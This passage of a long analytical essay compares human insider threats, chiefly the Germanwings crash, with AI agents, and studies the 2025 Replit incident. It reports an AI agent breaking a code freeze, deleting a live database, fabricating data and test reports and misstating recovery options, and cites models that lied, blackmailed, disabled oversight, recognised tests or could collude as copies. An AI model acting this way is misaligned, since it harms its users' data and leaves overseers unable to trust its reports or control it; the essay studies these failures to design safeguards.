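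Both critics worried mainly about compatibility. When two companies' programs failed to work together, someone had to be able to find out which one had broken the rules. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a deceptive component, because such a component would give a false account of its beliefs.

Wooldridge kept the mental vocabulary but defined it in terms of the program's internal states. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the program's current internal state. For example, if a program's memory reads "door closed" only when the door is closed, then the program knows the door is closed whenever its memory reads that. Anyone with the code and a model of the surrounding system can, in principle, prove whether the program follows the rule of sending "inform" only when it knows the content. Because a program can only know true statements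 in this sense, an honest mistake breaks the rule just as a lie does. An inspector can therefore enforce the rule without distinguishing mistakes from lies, but correcting the cause still requires distinguishing them.

Wooldridge also added a "commit" message, by which a program guarantees to perform an action before some condition comes about. The sender complies only if it has the information that it will perform the action in time. He offered the language as a proof of concept and demonstrated it on a simple system. The definitions would apply in principle to a language model, which also has internal states. A proof of compliance would have to cover every conversation that could follow the promise, which is far more work than checking a short program.

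### Commitments on the record

Singh instead defined messages by their social effects. Under this approach, Alice's "yes" creates a public commitment to Bob whatever she is thinking, much as a bid at an auction binds a bidder who never meant to pay. Group members agree in advance which messages create which commitments, and anyone who can see the messages and the relevant actions can judge whether a member has kept their commitments.

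Under this approach, a feigned promise creates the same obligation as a sincere one, so Bob can hold Alice to her promise without first establishing whether she meant it. Programs from different makers can work under one set of rules without revealing their code. Some honesty requirements can also be replaced by rules that can be checked publicly. A group of trading programs cannot check that a seller sincerely believes its price is fair, but it can require the seller to quote every buyer the same price on the same day, and buyers can compare quotes.

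But a public commitment only establishes what Alice owes Bob, and he still has to predict what she will do. If she is penalized for breaking a promise, she has more reason to refuse at the outset when she doesn't intend to keep it. Her "yes" would then be evidence of her intentions again, if she cares about the penalty. However, Bob will have clear proof that Alice broke her promise to signal before leaving only after her tail lights have disappeared and he is already lost.

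The formal theory was best at explaining Alice's duty to tell Bob when she discovers that the goal is impossible, but this is also the hardest commitment to put on record, because the discovery happens in her head. If she drives on for an hour and then says that she has only just realised she is lost, Bob cannot show otherwise. The partners can replace the private event with a public one, for example by agreeing that Alice will stop and check a map whenever they pass the same junction twice. This works only for trouble that leaves a visible trace and that someone thought of in advance, so Alice could keep every such promise and still take Bob to the wrong town.

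### Old theories and language-model agents

In a 2026 survey, Mirsky and colleagues, including Singh and Peter Stone, argue for reviving this research. Developers now connect language-model agents to one another and to tools through shared protocols. Mirsky and colleagues point out that connecting agents does not settle who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the agents share, or how the plan should change if one of them cannot deliver. Classical teamwork theories represent these things explicitly. Mirsky and colleagues want the software that coordinates agents to keep a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments, so that a failure leads to proper coordination and not just another call to the model.

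In their example, a user asks a personal assistant to organise a busy week. The assistant may move routine appointments by itself but should get approval before it cancels an important meeting. If the coordinating software records this limit as a commitment, it can compare the record with the calendar and catch an unapproved cancellation, whether the assistant forgot the limit or ignored it. As with the altitude limits, the software has to read the calendar directly and not rely on the assistant's report.

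The assistant might also have promised to report if it could not find a time that suited everyone. If it then says that Thursday at 7 a.m. was the only option, the calendar may show other times when the user was free, but not when the other participants said they were available. To check this, the software would also need their replies, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that participants may misrepresent their constraints to get a better slot.

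The survey does not claim that the old guarantees carry over unchanged. A guarantee proved for a formal model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction, lacks relevant information, or uses a tool with unexpected effects. STEAM's pilots exchanged requests and confirmations with fixed meanings, whereas a language model that replies "I'll take care of it" may have accepted the whole task, part of it, or a task it has misunderstood. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose an interpretation while a separate, explicit record holds the evidence for it and the remaining uncertainty. That would make misunderstandings easier to find. But a deceptive agent could still agree to the correct interpretation and not act on it.

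For strategic partners, the survey looks beyond the theories of commitment and recommends models of trust that separate a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate. STEAM's designers could ignore this distinction because they had programmed the willingness themselves. The survey also recommends mechanisms that make truthful reporting a participant's best strategy, so that fewer lies need to be detected afterwards. These mechanisms work only under assumptions about what the participants want and can do, and we can't be sure what a possibly misaligned AI model wants.

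Mirsky and colleagues blame the year's security incidents partly on language-model researchers who neglected the older literature on agents. This criticism is fair for confused responsibilities and forgotten limits, since explicit commitments directly remedy both. It is less convincing for an agent that conceals what it is doing, because Levesque and colleagues said in 1990 that their theory could not detect such an agent.

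## Germanwings Flight 9525 and the hostile insider

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner kept the captain locked out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The fullest account is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Unlike the fuel-saving copilot and the uncommitted Alice, who were imaginary, he was a real team member who had abandoned the team's goal and hidden it. Security specialists call someone who uses legitimate access in harmful ways an insider. "Hostile" here describes what he did to the flight. He was seriously ill, possibly with psychotic depression.

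### What each person knew

The Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf and levelled off at 38,000 feet. Before leaving the cockpit, the captain handed radio duties to the co-pilot, who acknowledged. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. Almost three minutes later, a controller in Marseille noticed and asked about the descent. Nobody answered that call or the ten that followed. Someone outside the cockpit requested entry at the keypad, then called over the interphone, knocked, and struck the door violently. The aircraft hit the ground about ten minutes after it began to descend.

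| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The captain | A colleague with above-standard ratings had accepted the handover | The illness |
| The controllers | The aircraft was descending and nobody answered | The altitude the co-pilot had selected, and that he was alone |
| The airline | He had taken some sick leave | Doctors had written other sick notes, one covering the day of the crash |
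| The aeromedical examiners | He had recovered from severe depression in 2009 | He had fallen ill again after their last examination, in July 2014 |
| His private doctors | He had serious symptoms, and one doctor suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment | Probably, that he was still flying |
| Pilots who flew with him | He behaved normally at work | The illness |

Together, these people knew enough to keep him on the ground. Hutchins's method of following information from one person to the next shows that it stopped with the co-pilot himself. Doctors gave him sick notes to send to the airline, and he withheld three. A doctor could have reported him directly, but German law punishes breaches of medical confidentiality with up to a year in prison. The law excuses acts that avert an imminent danger, but BEA found no clear guidance on when a pilot's illness counts as one.

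The flight to Barcelona that morning also held a warning sign. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot set the target altitude to 100 feet for three seconds. Later, over a period of nearly two minutes, he had it set to 100 feet most of the time. The aircraft did not respond, because of the autopilot's mode. He returned to a normal setting two seconds before the captain buzzed to come back in. The BEA thinks he may have been rehearsing.

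Anyone who had seen only the first three seconds would reasonably have assumed it was a slip of the hand. The longer episode is harder to explain that way, particularly as it ended just before the captain returned. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude to the ground throughout, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. The flight recorder held a complete record an hour before the next take-off, but nobody had reason to read it.

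### A lock against outsiders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. On this aircraft, a crew member outside could enter a code to sound a buzzer, and the pilot inside could then unlock the door. In case the pilot had collapsed, the crew member could also enter an emergency code, which opened the door after 15 seconds unless the pilot intervened. The pilot could refuse either request with a switch that also disabled the keypad for five minutes.

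The designers took silence from the cockpit to mean an unconscious pilot and refusal to open the door to mean an attacker outside. They did not plan for a pilot who refused entry for reasons of his own, and the door protected him as it would have protected a crew from hijackers. BEA concluded that regulators had never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

A captain's override of the door lock would have helped on the Germanwings flight, but it would have been dangerous on a JetBlue flight in 2012, when the captain became incoherent, left the cockpit, and tried to use his code to get back in. The first officer kept him out, passengers restrained him, and an off-duty captain helped the first officer land safely. In 2013, a captain in Namibian airspace locked out his co-pilot and crashed the aircraft, killing 33 people. No rule based on rank would have worked in all three cases.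 BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys, and moving the door behind the lavatory, but recommended none of them because it judged attacks from outside to be the greater threat.

### Checks that needed a willing colleague

A joint cognitive system analysis would normally look for a confusing display, a lapse of attention or a misunderstanding. None of these caused the crash. The equipment worked, and the co-pilot entered the altitude he meant to enter. What he did was a violation, a deliberate departure from the rules. He had also gained complete control of the aircraft, while the captain had the authority to command it but no access to the controls. The remaining checks all needed his help:

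- The controllers could see that the aircraft was descending, but could correct it only by asking the pilot.
- The ground-proximity alarm sounded for the last 25 seconds, instructing the pilot to pull up.
- Medical rules tolerate roughly a 1% yearly chance that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. This assumes that the second pilot is in the cockpit and that the first is not working against him.
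- Between yearly examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their own illness.

For mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, BEA suggested a risk limit of 0.01% instead of the usual 1%, and admitted that it might be hard to meet. It also doubted that self-reporting can work when an illness affects a pilot's judgment or when the pilot has too much to lose by being honest. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his future income. Wanting to keep their careers gives pilots a strong reason to obey the rules and also to hide any illness that would disqualify them.

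### Trust in high-reliability organisations

Airlines rely on many of the habits recommended in high-reliability organisation theory. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to learn how they did dangerous work with so few disasters. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits such organisations share, including preoccupation with failure (treating small anomalies as possible signs of a larger problem) and deference to expertise (letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank). They also use redundancy, with several people or devices watching the same thing.

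Trust makes these habits possible, because people who expect punishment keep quiet about their mistakes. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. His commanders diverted the aircraft in the air until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him in public.

An insider can exploit the same trust. Small anomalies are useful warnings when people make honest mistakes that others can see, but the Germanwings co-pilot flew well and his colleagues saw nothing to report. Deference to expertise gives the most influence to the person others are least able to check. Redundancy helps less if everyone assumes somebody else is watching.

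Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, observe that casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, whereas organisations with carefully selected staff tend to think insider threats are a problem for other organisations. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, her security staff strengthened the defences around her house against attack from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them a long-serving favourite, then killed her.

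Suspicion also does harm, because people confide less in colleagues who are watching them for signs of disloyalty. BEA's recommendations mostly try to make it easier for pilots to be honest instead. BEA wants airlines to reduce the financial loss when a pilot becomes unfit to fly, and to promote support groups run by fellow pilots. Germanwings pilots already had access to such groups, but BEA found no record that the co-pilot had used one.

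### Vetting, monitoring and more guards

Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training in 2008, after tests of ability and personality. The co-pilot was among those accepted, and became ill within months. Bunn and Sagan give similar examples of the limits of vetting. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow, and a Russian worker who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 had been a trusted employee for years.

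Continuing evaluation can catch people who change after they are hired, but examining everyone thoroughly would wrongly flag many harmless people. Suppose one pilot in 100,000 is planning to crash an aircraft, and a psychiatric examination wrongly flags 1% of the others. Examining 100,000 pilots would ground about 1,000 harmless ones to find at most one dangerous one. Most of the specialists BEA consulted therefore opposed intensive examination of all pilots, though BEA favoured closer follow-up of those with a history of mental illness. After 2009, no psychiatrist took part in renewing the co-pilot's medical certificate.

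How well a reporting channel works depends on what happens to the reports. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. According to Bunn and Sagan, removing him would have been slow and troublesome, the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists, and his formal evaluations were all positive. The Army kept the detailed files that might have revealed a pattern only at each post, and destroyed them when an officer moved on.

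Limiting access works where a job can be divided up, but a pilot must be able to bring the aircraft down to the ground in order to land it. Guards need wide access too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways that hiring more guards may weaken security at nuclear plants. Extra guards may share a weakness or bring in an insider (common-mode error), may each leave the work to others (social shirking), or may make managers feel safe enough to take greater risks (overcompensation). If each guard has one chance in 1,000 of being an insider, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 50 has about a 5% chance. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results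 supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A larger force also stops more outsiders, so whether it is safer overall depends on how much damage one guard can do alone.

Two-person rules are meant to reduce that damage. If a vault opens only for two managers together, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. But an outside event can affect both managers at once. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault had such a rule, by holding two managers' families hostage.

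### The second person in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. This is weaker than the two-person rule for a bank vault, because a pilot can still crash the aircraft without anyone else's consent. The attendant can open the door, and BEA thought another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But BEA also listed crashes in 1982 and 1994 in which a pilot forced an aircraft down while the other pilot sat beside him.

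Many pilots disliked the recommendation. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To balance the groups, EASA drew a weighted sample of 268, in which 81 respondents called the measure effective and appropriate and 165 disagreed. EASA warned that the results might not represent the industry, and the survey recorded opinions rather than incidents. An EASA task force had found in 2015 that airlines in many countries had long used the procedure without reported problems.

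EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. According to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, they argued that opening the door more often and giving more people access made an attack from outside more likely. AirlineRatings' *Australia eases Germanwings two-person cockpit rule* quotes further objections from Australia's regulator that the second person might distract the pilot or accidentally touch a switch, and was away from safety duties in the cabin.

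In May 2026 EASA reversed itself in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), which again recommends two people in the cockpit but exempts airlines that demonstrate equivalent safety by other means. EASA points to experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines, and judges that the added risks do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. Most of its argument concerns pilots who collapse while alone, and this part is strong because an attendant can open the door and call for help. The evidence that the rule stops a determined pilot is much weaker, and such events are so rare that statistics are unlikely to show whether it does.

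### An AI model as the insider

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply this experience to AI. Their definition of a human insider centers on betrayed trust, and they say it also fits an AI if "entity" replaces "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make a similar case to the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. Most of the government's rules on insiders refer to "a person", so they may not cover a model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm if the first two measures fail.

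They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This fairly describes the possible damage, since a leak is just as harmful whether a person or a model causes it. But measures against insiders rely on facts about people that are not true of models.

| Measure | What an AI model lacks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A biography, with debts, referees and perhaps a criminal record | Fast tests that can be repeated exactly |
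| Continuing evaluation | Family, friends and doctors who might notice a change | Detailed logs, but also sudden changes after an update or a new instruction |
| Two-person rules | Independence, if the second "person" is a copy | A second reader for every action |
| Limited access | The slowness that limits how much one person can take or damage | Work that often requires access to large amounts of data |
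| Reporting channels | A licence and a salary to lose | Other models that can report it, or make false reports |

Martin and Mercer suggest that a model card, the developer's description of a model and its test results, could serve as a kind of CV. But the company selling the model writes the card, and nobody yet keeps the equivalent of a criminal record. Testing is more promising. Testers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times with no memory of earlier runs, which was impossible with the Germanwings co-pilot. In half the runs, they can make it seem to the model that nobody is watching, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that it would act harmfully in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases.

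Pistillo and colleagues caution that bad behaviour in an artificial test does not prove that a model would behave badly in use, and good behaviour may not carry over either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. A pilot can also hide symptoms from an examiner, but he has to do so in person at every examination. If a model has learned to recognise tests, all its copies can too. Even an accurate test result leaves some risk at scale, because a fault that appears once in 1,000 cases would appear about 1,000 times in a million.

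A model that passes a test once may still become a threat later. Most known human insiders turn hostile after joining their organisation, and Martin and Mercer expect something similar from models, whose behaviour can shift when they meet new data, when developers revise their instructions, or when an attacker inserts instructions. Repeating the tests after every update makes sense and costs far less than re-examining a workforce.

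A model has no career, so the threat of dismissal gives it no obvious reason to behave. Martin and Mercer therefore aim deterrence at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model, not at the model itself. It would be risky to assume that a model also lacks the co-pilot's reason for hiding a problem, since Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models lied, blackmailed people, or tried to disable their oversight.

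British guidance on human insiders is to look for capability, opportunity and motivation. Barrett and colleagues avoid the question of motive. In their worked example, a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent assumes that the agent is misaligned and concentrates on what it can do and what would catch it. An employer could hardly treat its staff this way without losing their trust. There is less reason to avoid this assumption with a model, but managers who start from it will also take unnecessary precautions against many models.

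### Why two copies are not two people

The obvious way to apply a two-person rule to AI is to have a second model approve the first one's actions. If both are copies of the same model, they share learned parameters, and therefore blind spots and tendencies. An attacker's text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Copies may also be able to collude without communicating, because each can predict the other's likely behavior by considering what it would do itself.

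The arithmetic of the bank vault shows how much this matters. If each of two reviewers has a probability *p* of going along with a harmful action, and the correlation between them is *r*, the probability that both do is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each fail in one case in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001) and their failures are independent (*r* = 0), both fail in the same case once in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about once in 10,000. If they always fail together (*r* = 1), it rises to once in 1,000, and the second reviewer adds no protection.

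Real copies usually fall between these extremes. Models generate text partly at random, so a second copy can catch a chance slip by the first, and a copy told to look for faults may notice what the copy doing the task missed. This is useful protection against mistakes, but it is much weaker against a tendency that both copies share, which is the case a two-person rule is meant to cover.

Martin and Mercer recommend checking models with others from different vendors, much as colleagues monitor one another. That should lower the correlation, but probably not to zero, because vendors train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Some safeguards do not depend on any model's judgment. The robot maker in Barrett and colleagues' example plans to put physical limits on its robots that no code can override. These limits would hold even if every copy of the coding agent approved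 the same dangerous change.

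## The Replit database deletion and the categories of human error

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's live database. The public record consists mostly of the customer's posts, his screenshots of what the agent told him, and short statements from Replit. Specialists who classify human error start from what the person intended, but in this case nearly all the evidence about intention comes from the agent itself. The Germanwings investigators, by contrast, had a flight recorder that registered every altitude the co-pilot selected.

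### Nine days with a coding agent

Replit is a website where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, an investor whose company SaaStr runs a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours building an application there. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

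He enjoyed the first week. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his post from 17 July, his eighth day, complaining that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (a check on one small part of a program). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he also described a 4,000-record database full of fictional people.

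Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but on 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his live database. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's messages at the greatest length. The agent first told him that the system had worked when he last logged in but that "now the database appears empty", and that something must have cleared it in between. It then said that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission. It said it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the program, reported no changes. It admitted breaking the directive "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in its instruction file.

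The agent added that nobody could undo the deletion, because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked. He went back to building, and on 20 July posted that users had no way to enforce a freeze on such a service. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

The stakes were modest. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the data were real but the application was a demonstration. The Stack was more sceptical and pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

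### What rests on the agent's word

| Claim | Evidence apart from the agent's account |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | His own posts |
| The `db:push` command did the damage | None in the published accounts |
| The agent panicked | None |
| Nobody could restore the data | False, since Lemkin restored them |
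| The agent did not know about rollback | Masad said it lacked the right internal documentation |

The agent's story also has a gap, because the agent said the database looked empty before it ran the command that supposedly emptied it. If Drizzle really reported no changes, that command may have altered nothing. An earlier command may have deleted the data, or a faulty query may have made a full database look empty, leading the agent to destroy it while trying to repair it. Only a record of the commands in order could show what happened.

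The agent's confession doesn't help much in explaining why it deleted the database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question that prompted it: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed in nearly the same words. When Lemkin pressed it for reasons, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 because he asked for a score. A language model asked for a reason will usually give a plausible one, and many people in the human writing it learned from say they panicked. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the account by Lemkin's own company, still includes the panic in its explanation, though in quotation marks.

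*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need instead. The main item is a complete activity log, covering everything the model received and produced, what its tools returned, and any reasoning it wrote down. Such logs may not be kept for long. When the paper was written, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV.

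### Reason's categories

The British psychologist James Reason set out the standard classification in *Human Error* (1990). He sorted unsafe acts by whether the person intended the act and whether they intended its consequence.

| Category | Act intended? | Harm intended? | Example from database work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | No | A programmer means to clear the test database and clicks on the live one |
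| Lapse | No | No | A programmer forgets to switch back to the test database after a break |
| Rule-based mistake | Yes | No | A programmer trusts a rule of thumb ("no changes reported, so it's safe") where it doesn't hold |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Yes | No | A programmer with no rule to go by reasons from a wrong picture of how the backups work |
| Routine violation | Yes | No | The team skips the required sign-off, as it does every week |
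| Exceptional violation | Yes | No | A programmer breaks a freeze once, to stop what looks like a loss of data |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | A programmer deletes the database to hurt the firm |

An investigator can use the two questions to identify slips, lapses and sabotage, but not to separate mistakes from ordinary violations, because in both the person meant to do the act but did not want the harm. To separate them, the investigator must also ask whether the person knew that the act broke a rule, since breaking a rule unknowingly is an error.

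One event can involve several categories. A driver who speeds commits a violation, and then has less time to recover after misjudging a bend.

### Four acts and their readings

If the agent's account is true, running the command was both an exceptional violation and a rule-based mistake, because the agent broke the freeze to deal with what it took to be an emergency and relied too heavily on Drizzle's message.

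The deletion could also have been something like a lapse. A language model acts on the text it is given, called its context, and in a long session the surrounding software may shorten or drop older text. If the instruction to freeze changes was no longer in the context, the agent had in effect forgotten it. The instruction may also have been present but had little effect on what the model did, which has no good human equivalent. Or the agent may not have known it was working on live data. SaaStr explains that Replit used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised either. That would make the damage a knowledge-based mistake, although the agent would still have broken the freeze. Nothing published suggests sabotage, since losing the data served no visible aim.

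The fabrications are harder to classify. Programmers often fill an unfinished application with invented records to test whether its pages work, and an agent that does this without saying so may only be careless. That explanation does not cover the agent's reports, one of which, according to heise online, falsely stated that almost all systems were working. Such a report makes the agent's work look better than it is, which would fit a stable tendency to produce the appearance of success, but a single day's complaints are not enough to establish that tendency.

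The fabrications were also violations if Lemkin had forbidden them, but it is unclear whether he had. He said he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". In The Register, the remark comes shortly after the mention of the fictional people, whereas SaaStr applies the eleven warnings to the freeze. If he meant the made-up data, the agent repeatedly broke a plain order, which would be a routine violation.

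The false claim about rollback was probably a knowledge-based mistake, stated with far too much confidence. Masad's explanation, missing documentation, would account for it. The claim also came with a full confession and made the damage look worse than it was, so it seems unlikely to have been an attempt to hide a fault. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide for users already said that a rollback reverses database changes, so Lemkin could have caught the mistake.

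The agent's first message, in which it reported that something had cleared the data, is a better candidate for concealment. If the agent had already run the destructive command, it was describing its own act as an unexplained event; otherwise, the message was an honest observation.

The breach on 20 July looks routine, since Lemkin had been complaining for days that the agent ignored his freezes. However, Replit did not yet offer a mode in which users could talk to the agent without also letting it change the code, so Lemkin was giving his order to stop to a tool that responded to requests by editing.

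### The culpability tree

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason turned these distinctions into a decision tree for managers judging whether someone deserves blame after an accident. It starts with the most blameworthy explanation and works down to the least.

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequence? If so, the tree ends at sabotage, as it would for the Germanwings descent. For an agent, an investigator can compare what it did with any plan it wrote beforehand, though Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the action. Replit's agent seems to have intended the command and not the loss.
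2. Was the person ill, or under the influence of an unauthorised substance? This has no clear meaning for a model. Malicious text hidden in a web page is perhaps the nearest thing, because it can derail an agent that otherwise works well, but nobody reported any here.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure, and was that procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? "Knowingly" can mean only that the instruction was in the model's context and that the model could state it correctly. The agent did quote the freeze afterwards, but that does not show what was in its context when it acted. If the answer is yes, the agent could have complied by reporting the empty database and waiting, so the deletion comes out as a possible reckless violation. The breach on 20 July comes out as system-induced, because the tool made the freeze hard to keep.
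4. If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, would a comparable person have done the same? This is the substitution test.
5. If a comparable person would have done better, can poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference? For a model the answer is always yes in some sense, since its behaviour comes from its training and its instructions. The tree can therefore never reach its next verdict, possible negligence.
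6. If a comparable person would have done the same, does this one have a history of unsafe acts? Reason then recommends corrective training or counselling. Lemkin's agent had a history by its ninth day, and he scolded it at length. It apologised at length too, which did nothing to the model's parameters.

Neil Johnston, who worked on aviation safety, proposed the substitution test. It involves imagining someone with similar qualifications and experience in the person's place and considering whether they would have acted differently given what was known at the time. If not, blaming the original person is inappropriate.

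It is unclear who should stand in for an AI agent in the substitution test. If the substitute is a copy of the same model and every copy also deletes the database, the agent passes and counts as blameless, but all of Replit's customers are exposed to the same fault because they use the same model. The agent might well pass again if the substitute is a rival's agent. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, erased an entire drive partition. A human developer would probably have asked before touching a database during a code freeze, so the agent fails if the substitute is a developer. But even a developer might not have guessed that the test data and the live data were in the same place.

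The tree makes more sense when applied to the people. Software firms usually keep test and live data apart, and SaaStr calls Replit's single database "not secure enough for any serious commercial application". A comparable firm would probably have done better. Lemkin, an investor working without a developer, does fairly well on the substitution test, except that he took the agent's word about the rollback.

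### Two taxonomies made for agents

Ezell and colleagues drop the question of intention. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in what an agent does, and state that this implies no human-like mental state. They sort the errors by the function that failed:

- observation, for example overlooking the freeze
- understanding, for example misreading "no changes detected"
- decision-making, for example putting an apparent emergency ahead of the freeze
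- action execution, for example sending the right command to the wrong database

A knowing breach of an instruction therefore counts as a decision-making error, and the closest entry in their list is wrong selection or prioritisation of goals. They treat the EchoLeak attack of 2025 this way. In that attack, hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Under cognitive errors, they say Copilot may have failed to tell the malicious commands from trusted requests, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. In Reason's terms, the first would be a mistake, while the second looks much more like a violation.

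They go further and count any "undesirable task" as a cognitive error, including an agent that manipulates a user into buying a product. "Error" is a strange word for that if the agent's training rewarded sales, because the agent is then competently pursuing the wrong goal. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme they cite as a precedent, separates errors from violations. Their framework does allow for the difference elsewhere, because it traces each cognitive error back to the system and its context, and lists training that reinforced the wrong goal among the possible causes.

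*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies incidents by what the user could see, stop or undo. It derives 12 failure modes from 695 incidents in two public databases, and an incident can belong to several modes. It gives the Replit deletion as an example of "insufficient control", a mode found in 81 incidents, and describes it as a case of an agent not following constraints. The deletion would fall under this mode whether the agent forgot the order or defied it. The mode also includes an Alexa speaker that played loud music at two in the morning while its owner was away and could not stop it from his phone.

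They group these together because they see a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests and can disregard. On this view, the agent's reason for disregarding Lemkin's freeze matters less than the fact that he could impose it only by instructing the agent.

Neither scheme has a separate category for an agent that gives a false account of its own work. Ezell and colleagues would presumably call Replit's false reports errors of understanding or undesirable tasks. Wang and colleagues would have to classify them by their effect, for example as a failure that went undetected.

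### One remedy or several

One advantage of classifying by behaviour is that different people can get similar results. When two researchers on Wang's team independently coded 139 incidents, their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers would probably agree less often on whether an agent "knew" it was breaking a rule. Classifying by behaviour also keeps an investigator from basing a diagnosis on an agent's confession.

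The best remedy is often the same either way. According to Replit's current documentation, the service keeps development and production databases separate so that test changes do not reach live data. That separation would have protected Lemkin's records whether the agent had forgotten the freeze, misread Drizzle or overridden its instructions.

The cause of an error matters more where no such barrier exists. Replit responded to the false rollback claim by making the agent search the company's documentation. This should work if the agent was ignorant, but if it was hiding something, the search would only help it know what to hide. SaaStr, which had called the claim a deception, wrote only that the agent would now "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly.

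The freeze raises the same problem. An agent that lost the instruction needs to receive it again before each action. An agent that read the instruction but gave it too little weight needs different training or fewer permissions, and repeating the instruction may not help much. If the eleven warnings were about the freeze, they are some evidence that repetition was not enough. Separate databases do not address the false test reports. For those, the user needs a test that runs outside the agent's control and sends its results directly to a person.

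The objection therefore seems right for a component that may be misaligned. Analysts who classify every breach as an error will tend to recommend better information and clearer instructions, neither of which would stop a bearing-taker from lying.

Investigators can draw the distinction without knowing the agent's intent. They could call an act a violation if the instruction was in the agent's context, the agent could restate it correctly, it had a permitted alternative, and it broke the instruction. They can check the first and third conditions in a log, and putting the agent back in the same situation can help them check the second. An act that meets all four conditions could still be a reaction to an emergency, obedience to a conflicting order or pursuit of the agent's own aim, so investigators would need further evidence before calling the agent deceptive. In Lemkin's case, the agent had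 a permitted alternative, because it could have stopped and asked him. Whether the deletion was a violation therefore depends mainly on whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's context when it ran the command.

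## Claude's break-ins of 2026 and no-blame investigation

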